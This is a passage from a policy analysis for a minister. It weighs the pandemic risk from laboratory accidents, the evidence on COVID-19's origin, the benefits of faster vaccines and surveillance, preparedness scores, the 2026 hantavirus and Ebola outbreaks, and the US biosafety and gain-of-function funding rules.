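Comparing laboratory risk with the natural baseline requires extending the estimates for a single laboratory to every laboratory that does such work. Klotz searched the scientific literature from 2012 to 2018 and found 14 facilities that had published research on the most worrying flu viruses, including bird flu made transmissible between mammals and old pandemic strains to which people have lost immunity. That count would leave out secret work, unpublished work and some papers in other languages. But the 14 facilities published only 17 papers in total in almost seven years, so some probably did the work only briefly.

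Klotz also calculated expected deaths for each facility, using the select agent infection rate and a 15 per cent chance that an escape becomes a pandemic. The result was 8,700 deaths a year if the virus was about as deadly as the 1918 flu, and 109 if it resembled seasonal flu. The table multiplies the single-laboratory estimates by 14 and compares all the estimates with the 2.5 million natural deaths.

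| Estimate | Yearly chance of an accidental pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the natural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier | Below 1 in 2 billion | Below 1 | Practically zero |
| Gryphon, accidents worldwide | 0.008 to 0.4% | 320 to 320,000 | 0.01 to 13% |
| Klotz | About 0.5% | 1,500 to 122,000 | 0.06 to 5% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.14 to 1.4% | 28,000 to 20 million | 1 to 800% |

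Excluding Fouchier's estimate and the 60 per cent death rate behind the 20 million figure, accidents with the riskiest flu research would add between almost nothing and an eighth to the natural toll, a small share of all pandemic risk. But this risk comes from perhaps 14 facilities, while the natural risk comes from countless contacts between people and animals. At the upper end of Klotz's estimate, a single facility would cause 8,700 expected deaths a year.

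No pandemic is known to have come from this research, but that is the likely outcome under every estimate in the table, so it cannot show which estimate is right. Even if 14 laboratories had worked continuously since 2012 with the highest yearly risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed, the chance of a pandemic by now would be only about 18 per cent.

No published estimate, including those in the table, covers accidental pandemics from all the world's BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories together. Klotz (2015) considered 30 laboratories working for ten years and, even with Fouchier's infection rate, estimated 4,200 expected deaths, because Klotz did not accept the steep reduction in onward spread. Fouchier (2015) replied that many of the safety arguments against gain-of-function research apply equally to work on natural pathogens. This is true, and it weakens the case for singling out a few experiments,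 but it also means that the total risk is higher than the table suggests, because the table omits most work on natural pathogens.

### The origin of COVID-19

The largest uncertainty about past laboratory accidents is whether one of them caused COVID-19. The first recognised cases were in Wuhan in December 2019, and many patients had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Swabs later taken there contained the virus, and some from the same stalls also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs and other animals that can carry it. SARS had passed to people through the wildlife trade in 2002, and Sharma and colleagues consider wildlife sales in Wuhan the likely source of COVID-19.

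But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and officials had removed the live animals before the main sampling began. In the first weeks, doctors were also looking for patients with a link to the market, which may have made the cluster there look tighter than it was.

The case for a laboratory origin begins with location. Wuhan has one of the world's leading centres for research on bat coronaviruses, while the bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives live many hundreds of kilometres away. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of its coronavirus work at BSL-2, and in 2018 it was a partner in an American-led proposal to alter viruses of this kind, which the US defence research agency turned down. This makes an accident plausible. However, no public evidence shows that the institute had the COVID-19 virus, or one close enough to become it, before the outbreak. China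 has not released the laboratory records that could rule this out.

The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested Covid-19 began with a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at markets, and records of work and safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

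American intelligence agencies have not agreed on the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. In a summary published in June 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence. The Department of Energy (low confidence) and the FBI (moderate confidence) favoured a laboratory-related origin. The CIA was undecided at the time, but said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. The agencies did agree that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

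In a 2024 survey cited by Williams and colleagues, most experts thought COVID-19 probably had a natural origin, but roughly one in five gave some other origin a probability above 50 per cent.

These judgements are not independent, because everyone lacks the same Chinese records. Counting how many agencies or experts favour each origin is therefore less informative than it seems. The published scientific evidence favours a natural origin, but it does not justify treating a laboratory accident as a remote possibility. The market samples are physical traces, while the case for a laboratory origin rests mainly on opportunity.

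### The laboratory share of past deaths

The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about a million people each by the usual estimates, and that of 2009 killed perhaps 200,000. A commonly cited but poorly documented figure for the 1977 influenza pandemic is 700,000 deaths. For COVID-19, Madhav and colleagues quote a WHO estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. By these rough estimates, the five pandemics killed about 17.7 million people in total.

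| Pandemics included | Research caused only the 1977 flu | Research caused the 1977 flu and COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and COVID-19 since 1950 | 4% | 88% |
| The same, plus about 44 million deaths from HIV/AIDS | 1% | 25% |
| Influenza and COVID-19 since 1918, with 50 million deaths in 1918 | 1% | 23% |

If the 1977 flu was natural too, the share in the middle column is zero. Someone unsure about the origin of COVID-19 can take a weighted average. For the period since 1950, each 10 percentage points of probability assigned to a laboratory origin adds about 8 points to the expected laboratory share. A person who thinks a laboratory accident is 20 per cent likely would therefore attribute about a fifth of pandemic deaths in that period to research.

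Laboratories could account for a much smaller share of future pandemic risk than of past pandemic deaths. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and the world had one such accident every 75 years, these accidents would kill about 200,000 people a year on average. That is 8 per cent of the natural baseline, even though COVID-19 alone would account for most pandemic deaths since 1950. The shares differ because Madhav and colleagues expect most future deaths to come from natural pandemics far worse than any in that period. If such pandemics are less likely than they estimate, the laboratory share is higher.

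One accident is also a weak basis for a rate, and the number of high-containment laboratories has grown a lot since 1950. Still, the minister can use the 200,000 figure for a rough comparison. If research did cause COVID-19, halving the risk from laboratories would save about 100,000 expected lives a year. A better pandemic response would save as many if it cut deaths from natural pandemics by 4 per cent.

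## How fast a response can be, and how many lives that saves

A response can achieve much more than a 4 per cent cut in deaths, as vaccines did against COVID-19. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates from reported deaths that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in a year. The estimate rises to 19.8 million, a 63 per cent reduction in deaths, when it includes unreported deaths (CIDRAP, *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*). But the world achieved this without the minister's extra 100 million dollars, so the minister needs to know how much more time a faster response could save and how many deaths occur in that time.

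### From genome to vaccination

Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna had settled its vaccine design, according to Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2020). The Oxford team finished its design on day 17 (*Rapid development map for the ChAdOx1 nCoV vaccine (AZD 1222)*). The table breaks down the 326 days the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took to reach its first authorisation, using dates from the Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2021), and compares them with CEPI's plan for a 100-day vaccine.

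| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech in 2020 | CEPI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Design, first tests and first batches | 103 days | 30 days |
| Trials in people | 211 days | 60 days |
| Final review | 12 days | 10 days |
| Total | 326 days | 100 days |

Trials took almost two-thirds of the time. The early trials, which test safety and dose, lasted 95 days. The large trial then ran for 116 days before the company applied for authorisation in the United States. The final review looks short partly because British regulators, who authorised the vaccine first, had been examining the data as they came in.

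Moderna injected its first volunteer on day 65, 38 days before Pfizer and BioNTech, but received its first authorisation 16 days after they received theirs. It lost its head start in design and manufacture during the trials. A government that paid only for faster design would therefore gain very little.

Money does little to speed up a large trial that depends on volunteers catching the disease. Researchers get an answer sooner if the virus is spreading quickly near the trial sites, so a country that controls an outbreak well is a poor place to test a vaccine. The immune markers in the 100-day plan would avoid this problem.

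Earlier investment had mostly shortened the first stage. Oxford scientists already had a vaccine against MERS that targeted the spike protein, so they needed only the new virus's genetic information to adapt it, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *What the world learned from the speedy development of the COVID vaccine*. The university's manufacturing unit had also developed faster ways to make and test the virus stock from which it grows a vaccine. It supplied doses for the first trial 65 days after receiving the DNA.

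In 2020, developers also saved time by merging trial phases that normally run one after another and by building up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. CEPI counted 37 such innovations, old and new. Even so, the slowest of the authorised vaccines it compared took 706 days.

Day 100 was 20 April 2020. Moderna's first trial was then five weeks old, and neither Pfizer nor Oxford had injected a volunteer. To meet the target, developers would have had to finish all the work by then that took them until December.

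Wide use took much longer than authorisation. British health workers gave the first public dose on 8 December 2020. The world reached 100 million doses on day 386 and a billion on day 469, enough for one dose for about an eighth of its people. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, coverage was still below 50 per cent worldwide and 8 per cent in Africa, as Glennerster, Che and colleagues report in their DCP4 chapter, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. Global supply took more than two years to become sufficient, according to BFI's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022).

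### What a vaccine by day 100 would have saved

The estimate of more than eight million lives saved comes from Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues' *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024). They used a standard epidemic model, which moves people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. For each of 180 countries and territories, they adjusted the rate of spread until the model reproduced the actual excess deaths. They left out China because the outbreak began there and its population is large enough to dominate the result.

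They then reran the model with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020. In this run, each country began 232 days earlier than it really had but gave out doses at its historical pace. They counted deaths to the end of 2021.

In this scenario, vaccines would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths, or 57 per cent of the excess deaths in the period. About 4.8 million of these were in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had vaccinated few people before Delta arrived in 2021. Only 1.33 million were in high-income countries, because their actual vaccination campaigns had already prevented most of the deaths they could.

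Barnsley and colleagues valued the saving at 14.35 trillion dollars by counting the years of life that people would have gained. They got 22.61 trillion by giving each life saved in a country the same value, regardless of age. The second figure is higher because most of the people saved were old. More than half of that figure comes from high-income countries, where only 16 per cent of the averted deaths occurred, because the method values lives in richer countries more highly. The number of deaths averted is a better guide than either dollar figure for a comparison with laboratory safety.

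The estimate of 8.33 million deaths averted assumes that governments would have kept their restrictions the same. Barnsley and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which governments lifted restrictions over two months once enough people had received a vaccine. Deaths averted fell to 5.76 million, but countries had an average of 70 fewer days of restrictions. This scenario seems closer to what would have happened, because few governments would have kept schools and businesses closed for months after vaccinating most older people.

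The assumption about supply is harder to accept. When vaccination began in December 2020, manufacturers had spent much of the year expanding production while the trials ran. By 20 April they would have had barely three months to do so. The model shifts the whole campaign earlier, including doses from factories that companies hadn't yet built or converted. Earlier vaccination might also have changed how the virus evolved. If variants that evade immunity had appeared sooner, the vaccines would have saved fewer people.

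CEPI paid for the study, but Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it, and they state most of these uncertainties themselves.

They also estimated that if every country could have started on day 100 without running out of doses, and had reached at least 40 per cent coverage in the first year, the deaths averted would have risen from 8.33 million to 11.01 million. The extra 2.7 million, about a quarter of the total, would have come from more manufacturing, stronger health systems and fairer distribution together, so fairness alone would account for less. Watson and colleagues had estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the 40 per cent target by the end of 2021, with vaccines arriving when they actually did. Speed therefore seems to have mattered more than fairness for the total number of deaths, although poorer countries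 stood to gain most from both.

Another DCP4 chapter, summarised by Sharma and colleagues, gives a much more optimistic estimate for future pandemics. In a scenario where 38 million people would otherwise die, a 100-day vaccine prevents 99 per cent of the deaths. Sharma and colleagues say benefits on this scale depend on having enough manufacturing capacity before the pandemic starts. The 57 per cent from COVID-19 is a safer figure for planning because it reflects how countries actually distributed doses.

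Madhav and colleagues estimate that a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of occurring each year. If a 100-day vaccine saved 8.33 million lives in every such pandemic, it would save an expected 170,000 to 250,000 or so lives a year. The estimate should also allow for the chance that developers miss the 100-day target. If they had a 1 in 4 chance of meeting it, and a later vaccine brought no extra benefit, the expected saving would be about 40,000 to 60,000 lives a year.

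### The return on standby factories

The full analysis behind the BFI summary, by Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), covers the period after scientists have found a working vaccine. The three economists asked what it would be worth to have factories ready to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world's population within six months. At two doses each, that requires about 11 billion doses in half a year, or 22 billion a year. They allowed for some capacity that would not suit the successful vaccine, and arrived at 24 billion doses a year on top of routine needs.

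The programme would cost an estimated 60 billion dollars at the start and 5 billion a year for upkeep. It would prevent 539 billion dollars in expected losses from deaths, lost output and missed schooling, and save 32 billion that governments would otherwise spend on factories during a pandemic. If we count only the deaths it would prevent, each year of life saved would cost about 4,000 dollars, roughly a third of average income per person worldwide. Health economists usually consider that very good value.

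Much of the benefit depends on how often severe pandemics occur. Glennerster and colleagues estimated this from a record of epidemics since 1600, and medicine has changed a great deal since then. Their programme would also need many more factories during the pandemic to reach 70 per cent in six months. But the estimated benefits are so much larger than the costs that the programme would still be worthwhile if the true benefits were several times smaller.

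The minister's 100 million dollars would buy about one six-hundredth of the programme. That share could produce 40 million doses a year, enough to vaccinate 10 million people in six months, and would cost about 8 million dollars a year to maintain. At 4,000 dollars per expected year of life, it would save 25,000 expected years. The 4,000-dollar figure is an average for the whole programme, and a single factory could return much less if no suitable vaccine existed or a shortage of an ingredient held up production.

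Besides using warm factories, a government can pay manufacturers a retainer to keep spare production lines, as Germany did with five companies in 2022. Glennerster and colleagues also suggest subsidising mRNA flu vaccines, because companies can expand production of these more easily than production of vaccines grown in eggs. They estimate that a US programme would bring a net gain of more than 60 billion dollars even if no other country joined.

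Some ways to speed up vaccination cost almost nothing. When doses are scarce, health services can give smaller doses, or delay everyone's second dose so that more people get a first one. Governments can also accept a less effective vaccine if it arrives sooner. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that a 70 per cent effective COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth as much to society as a 95 per cent effective one that arrived two months later.

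### Why days matter most at the start

An uncontrolled outbreak grows by doubling. If it starts with N₀ infections and doubles every d days, the number after t days is N₀ × 2^(t/d). Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, a plausible rate for a respiratory virus. After 30 days, the number has doubled six times, to 6,400.

The difference determines whether contact tracing is possible. In the hantavirus outbreak that began on a cruise ship in 2026, health workers followed more than 650 contacts in 33 countries and territories, according to HNonline.sk's *Šírenie hantavírusu sa zastavilo, oznámila Svetová zdravotnícka organizácia* (2026). There were 13 cases, so each had about 50 contacts. At that ratio, a health service would have to find 5,000 people for 100 infections, which it could manage if well staffed. For 6,400 infections it would have to find 320,000,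 and that number would double again within the week.

Growth slows as people change their behaviour and governments impose restrictions. Between day 100 and the first vaccine approval in December 2020, COVID-19 infections doubled only five times, or about once every 45 days, according to figures in Proto (2022). A week's delay at that rate adds 11 per cent to total infections, whereas a week's delay at the earlier rate multiplies them by 2.6. In the summer of 2020, though, 11 per cent of the total was already more than a million people.

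A vaccine on day 100 would therefore have arrived after the days that mattered most, when a response depends on early detection and contact tracing. Sharma and colleagues credit Japan with making good use of limited staff. Its health authorities traced contacts backwards to find where each patient had caught the virus, and concentrated on crowded indoor places where one person could infect many.

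### What earlier warning has gained

In several cities during the Omicron wave, wastewater testing predicted a rise in COVID-19 cases five to ten days before the official counts showed it. If infections double every five days, a health service that acted on the warning would face between a quarter and half as many infections as one that waited for the official counts. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of wastewater testing, because official counts run late when testing centres are busy. Laboratories also knew which virus to look for, which they would not at the start of a new pandemic.

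Sharma and colleagues think that sequencing samples from patients could avoid weeks or months of unnoticed spread, but there is little evidence of how much time it has gained in practice. In the most important case, COVID-19, a Chinese company had sequenced most of the new virus from a patient's sample by late December 2019, within days of a doctor requesting it. The genome became public about two weeks later. The WHO then took several more weeks to gather enough evidence that the virus spread between people, and declared an international emergency on 30 January.

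If infections double every five days, they increase about sevenfold during a two-week delay. Faster sequencing machines could not have shortened this delay, because officials kept the result to themselves or waited for proof. Sharma and colleagues give two reasons why leaders hesitate. Early restrictions that succeed look unnecessary because few people fall ill, and a disease like COVID-19 seems manageable one patient at a time until it has infected millions. More surveillance will save few lives unless a government decides beforehand how it will respond to a warning.

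### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 also tested whether countries rated as well prepared would do better. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both then had some of the highest death tolls among rich countries. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths per person.

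Age explains part of this, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and the countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Suppose that 10 per cent of people become infected in each of two countries, and that the disease would normally kill 2 per cent of those infected in the older country and 0.4 per cent in the younger one. We would then expect 200 deaths per 100,000 people in the older country and 40 in the younger. If the actual figures are 100 and 50, the older country has twice the death rate but has done much better, because it had half as many deaths as expected while the younger country had 25 per cent more.

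High-scoring countries also count deaths more completely. A country with few tests and poor death registration can report a low toll during a severe epidemic. Ledesma and colleagues addressed both problems in BMJ Global Health in 2023, using estimated excess deaths instead of reported deaths and adjusting for age. The relationship then reversed, and countries with higher scores had lower death rates. Some of the researchers had helped produce the index, so they had an interest in this result, but both adjustments are clearly necessary.

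An earlier, less encouraging study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, published in The Lancet in 2022, compared 177 countries up to September 2021. It also adjusted for age and unreported cases, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a better predictor, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and one another. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the level in Denmark would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government about 13 per cent.

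The two analyses measure different outcomes, so they can both be right. Neither can prove cause and effect, because countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and more equal incomes, either of which could have helped. Still, there is good reason to expect trust to matter, because health workers can trace contacts only if people name them, and a vaccine works only if people accept it.

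An index also records what a country has, not whether officials will use it well. The United States had excellent laboratories in early 2020, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty and other laboratories had to wait weeks for permission to use their own. The evidence therefore suggests that another laboratory or stockpile will save fewer lives in a country whose leaders act late or whose people don't believe them, and the minister can't easily buy trust with 100 million dollars. It doesn't support the claim, sometimes made by critics of the index, that preparedness is useless.

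### Detection and control since 2024

When H5N1 bird flu reached American dairy cattle, the country had a vast veterinary system, and scientists had known about the virus for decades. Officials confirmed the infection in March 2024, but genetic analysis later suggested it had been spreading among cows for several months by then. From April, farmers had to test milking cows before moving them to another state. Even so, by mid-2025 the virus had infected more than 1,000 herds in 17 states, and about 70 Americans had caught it, mostly through work with cattle or poultry.

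Sharma and colleagues point out that a farmer who reports sick cows risks losing animals or sales, and that officials may fear the effect on trade or their own reputation. They recommend fair compensation to make reporting worthwhile. The US government began to pay farmers for lost milk in mid-2024, but the virus continued to spread, so payment that comes months into an outbreak may not be enough. There was no sustained spread between people, because of the nature of the virus rather than the response.

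The 2026 hantavirus outbreak went much better. The first patient on a cruise ship carrying 147 people fell ill on 6 April, and the WHO received a report on 2 May (WHO, *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country*, 2026). Two days later there were seven known or suspected cases, three of them fatal. Health authorities isolated patients and followed their contacts as passengers travelled home. No new case appeared after 25 May, and the WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July (ABC News, *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine*, 2026). The final toll was 13 cases and three deaths (Turner, *The hantavirus outbreak is over, WHO declares*, 2026).

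The authorities did this without a vaccine and after the cluster had gone unrecognised for almost four weeks. They were also lucky that the virus, Andes, does not spread easily between people and that the ship had a complete list of everyone on board. If cases had been doubling every five days among people nobody had listed, they would have doubled more than five times before anyone recognised the outbreak.

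Both detection and control failed in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Genetic sequencing indicated that the outbreak began in February, but officials did not declare it until 15 May, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Doctors had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid. Laboratories then tested for the most common type of Ebola virus, but the cause was a rare type, Bundibugyo. Broad sequencing of patients' samples is meant to prevent such delays, but in this outbreak sequencing indicated the start date only after the virus had spread widely.

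By August, 60 to 70 per cent of new cases were in people whom health workers had not been monitoring as contacts. Unpaid health workers were on strike, rebel groups threatened response teams, and some residents believed that Ebola wasn't real. The virus does not spread through the air, and health workers had contained the cases that reached other regions, as Nibramich (2026) reported in *DRC*. Since the same virus caused the cases in both places, the difference in containment probably had more to do with conflict, staffing and trust than with knowledge of the virus.

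The country had recorded 4,200 confirmed cases by 10 August. By 7 September the total had reached 6,757, with 3,267 deaths (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). *Ebola Outbreak Shows Signs Of Containment In Northeastern DRC* (Fletcher, 2026) reported early progress that month in Ituri province, while the outbreak was still expanding elsewhere. By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). If these counts are comparable, the doubling time lengthened from about six weeks in August to about 14 weeks in the autumn. That suggests the response was slowing the virus without an approved vaccine, although too late to save thousands of people.

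The outbreak also shows how far the world was from a 100-day vaccine in 2026. Ebola viruses are among the best-studied threats, and vaccines against the most common type already existed. Yet expert groups did not recommend the first vaccines designed against Bundibugyo for testing in the outbreak until early November, almost six months after the declaration, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). A vaccine 100 days after the declaration would have arrived on 23 August. It might have protected many of the more than 4,000 people who fell ill between early September and mid-November. If doctors had recognised the virus in February, the 100 days could have ended around the beginning of June, before most of the infections.

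## What laboratory safety rules achieve and what they cost

A laboratory safety rule that works prevents an outbreak, whereas a response can start months late, as it did against Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Governments can make permitted work safer through training, equipment, inspection and incident reporting, or they can forbid some work. The minister needs to judge these options separately, because making work safer mainly costs money, while the main drawback of a ban is that scientists don't learn what the forbidden work would have shown.

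### Making permitted work safer

Without data on cost-effectiveness, nobody can say how many accidents another million dollars of training would prevent. There is better evidence that some safety measures work. Mahoney and colleagues (1997) estimated that hepatitis B infections among American health workers, including laboratory staff who handle blood, fell from about 17,000 in 1983 to about 400 in 1995. Much of the decline was due to a vaccine, though hospitals also adopted safer ways to handle needles and blood in those years. Many of the pathogens in BSL-4 laboratories have no vaccine.

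Safety cabinets keep contaminated air away from the worker, but they do little to prevent human error, which caused most of the incidents that Klotz examined. Changes that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as replacing sharp instruments with blunt ones, are probably more reliable than training, which may fail when a technician is tired.

Poor maintenance caused the British foot-and-mouth leak of 2007. The organisations on the site knew that the old drains needed repair but had disagreed for years about who should pay. Repairs would almost certainly have cost far less than the outbreak did. An inspector with the power to stop work at the site until the drains were fixed could have ended the dispute.

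Monitoring can catch accidents that other precautions miss. The Dutch sewage tests, for example, revealed a laboratory worker's poliovirus infection. The worker isolated until the infection cleared, and nobody else is known to have caught the virus.

Suppose isolation makes an infected worker 100 times less likely to start an outbreak, but only if someone notices the infection. If laboratories notice half of all infections, the average risk of an outbreak is about 50 per cent of what it would be without isolation. If monitoring raises the share noticed to 90 per cent, the risk falls to about 11 per cent. Better monitoring therefore reduces the danger to the public almost fivefold without changing the number of accidents.

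Sewage testing suits poliovirus unusually well because infected people shed it for weeks, and a strain that has vanished from nature can only have come from a laboratory or a vaccine plant. A laboratory strain of flu would be much harder to spot in the sewage of a city where thousands of people have ordinary flu. Regular tests of the workers might work better for flu.

Incident reports let other laboratories learn from an accident, but only if people file them. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A laboratory worker who reports a spill may instead face an investigation and a halt to the project, which is one reason to expect that some workers hide spills. A better reporting system would make safety look worse at first, because recorded accidents would rise even if actual accidents fell.

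If the minister's 100 million dollars were split evenly among the roughly 530 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories that Williams and colleagues counted, each would get about 190,000 dollars. That might pay for a safety officer for a year or two, but not for new ventilation. If the money went only to the 14 facilities that Klotz identified as publishing on the most worrying flu viruses, each would get about 7 million dollars.

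Gryphon's estimate of the worldwide risk implied between 320 and 320,000 expected deaths a year from accidents. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save an expected 32 to 32,000 lives a year. Nobody knows whether 100 million dollars would achieve even that. Better evidence would narrow the range. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists more support for biosafety research among the options for Congress. A trial comparing accident rates in laboratories with different training or monitoring would cost a small part of the minister's budget.

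### How countries score on biosafety

The first Global Health Security Index, in 2019, gave countries an average of 22.8 out of 100 for biosafety and 16 for biosecurity. Two-thirds of countries were in the bottom tier for biosafety and four-fifths for biosecurity. Countries averaged 1.7 for oversight of research that others could use to cause harm.

Many of the countries with low scores have no high-containment laboratories, so their lack of rules poses little danger. The scores of countries that do have them matter more. Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz reported in 2021 that only about a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored highly for both biosafety and biosecurity. Of 23 countries with these laboratories, only Australia, Canada and the United States had a national policy for overseeing dual-use research.

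A low score in a country that is building BSL-4 laboratories is a reason for concern, even though the scores don't measure how often laboratory workers fall ill. If the minister is willing to spend abroad, helping such a country could prevent more accidents than further improving a well-run laboratory at home.

### The NIH's draft biosafety policy

In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace its main biosafety rules, which were written nearly 50 years ago, in the early days of genetic engineering. The current rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they don't apply to experiments on unmodified natural viruses, although separate licensing rules cover the most dangerous agents. An NIH comparison (2026) lists the main changes.

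| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Work that may endanger human health and involves natural human pathogens, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins or prions |
| Proof of compliance | A registered biosafety committee, with yearly updates | A written assurance that the NIH must approve every four years |
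| Reports from BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Definite or potential exposures, immediately | Any incident, including potential exposures |
| Reports from all laboratories | Significant accidents and illnesses, within 30 days | Confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infections, and releases that could endanger the community |

The wider scope fits the record of past accidents. Marburg in 1967, smallpox in 1978 and SARS in 2004 were all natural viruses, so a rule about genetic engineering would not have covered them. The draft would also apply to all biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if a company or charity paid for the experiment, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

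The NIH says it will cut paperwork for low-risk research, and that institutions will need resources and guidance to apply the new rules. The biosafety committees that already review experiments at each institution would do much of the work. Since June 2025, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* has required these committees to post their meeting minutes online.

Public comments on the policy closed on 19 October 2026. It would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version, so it could not bind anyone before the middle of 2027. The policy relies mainly on institutions to assess their own risks and report their own accidents. This is cheaper than sending inspectors, but it does little to reduce their motive to conceal accidents.

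### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The American ban began with the executive order of May 2025. Two days later, according to its *Implementation Update*, the NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked scientists to look for such work in their existing projects. In June the NIH ended its support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. The July 2026 policy turned this suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding.

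The U.S. Government lists seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or the protection that a vaccine gives against it
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
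- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an agent that is extinct or that health authorities have eradicated.

The ban covers an experiment only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the text is a surge of patients that stops a health system from working properly. Others are trade losses for an important farm product and harm to tourism, hunting or fishing. A plant disease that doesn't affect human health could therefore qualify.

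| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of a listed outcome, with significant consequences | Barred |
| Could potentially have a listed outcome, with significant consequences | Allowed if a review board finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Takes place in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | Barred |
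| Takes place in another country and could pose a threat | Allowed if the funder judges local oversight adequate |

The line between the first two types depends on probability. Research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy does not define "substantial risk". If experts thought an experiment had a 5 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible, one official could call that risk substantial and bar the work, while another could send it to the board. A few worked examples in the policy could have avoided much of this uncertainty.

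A single review board will serve all federal agencies, with members from fields such as microbiology, biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. Scientists whose work might qualify must first assess its risks and benefits with a committee at their own institution, and change the experiment to keep it outside the ban. The board then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. Officials can ask for a 30-day review in a declared emergency, or if the research is critical to national security.

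Funding agencies set up the board themselves, its members can include officials, and the agency still makes the final decision. So NIH director Jay Bhattacharya was only partly right when he wrote in The Wall Street Journal, as Huxiu reported, that agencies would no longer assess their own work. But the board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year, so outsiders will be able to see when an agency ignores its advice.

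**Medical countermeasures.** The policy states that it does not prohibit developing "essential medical products" or countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons, but it gives developers no separate way to get permission. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a possible contribution to countermeasures against the possible harm. A team that needs to adapt a virus to mice to test a drug would still have to persuade officials that the consequences could not be serious, or go through the board's review. The exemption will protect such work only if officials interpret it broadly.

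A scientist who finds that an experiment may fall under the ban must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future federal money for the life sciences. Each grant will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their research is outside the ban.

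A scientist can also face penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous. This gives laboratories a strong reason to watch for surprises, which earlier rules did not. The risk of penalties may also encourage them to avoid any experiment with an uncertain result. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers often can't predict an experiment's result, and that this is why they do the experiment.

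### What has happened since July

The White House approved the policy on 20 July and released it on 28 July (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Agencies had 90 days to establish the board, so the deadline was 18 October if counted from approval or 26 October if counted from release. CIDRAP reported that the policy would come into force in mid-November, when the 120 days for agencies to issue detailed guidance ended. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days for such guidance, which would extend the deadline into January 2027.

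In late November the NIH's guidance was still pending, and it seems the board's members had not been announced by early December. The funding ban exists, but there is no working procedure yet for deciding which projects it covers. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project on hold until both the guidance and the board are in place. If both were in place in mid-January and the board took its full 90 days, a project that needed its approval would restart in about April 2027.

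On 5 November the White House issued the rules for buying synthetic DNA that the executive order called for, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from suppliers that check both the customer and the DNA sequence. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

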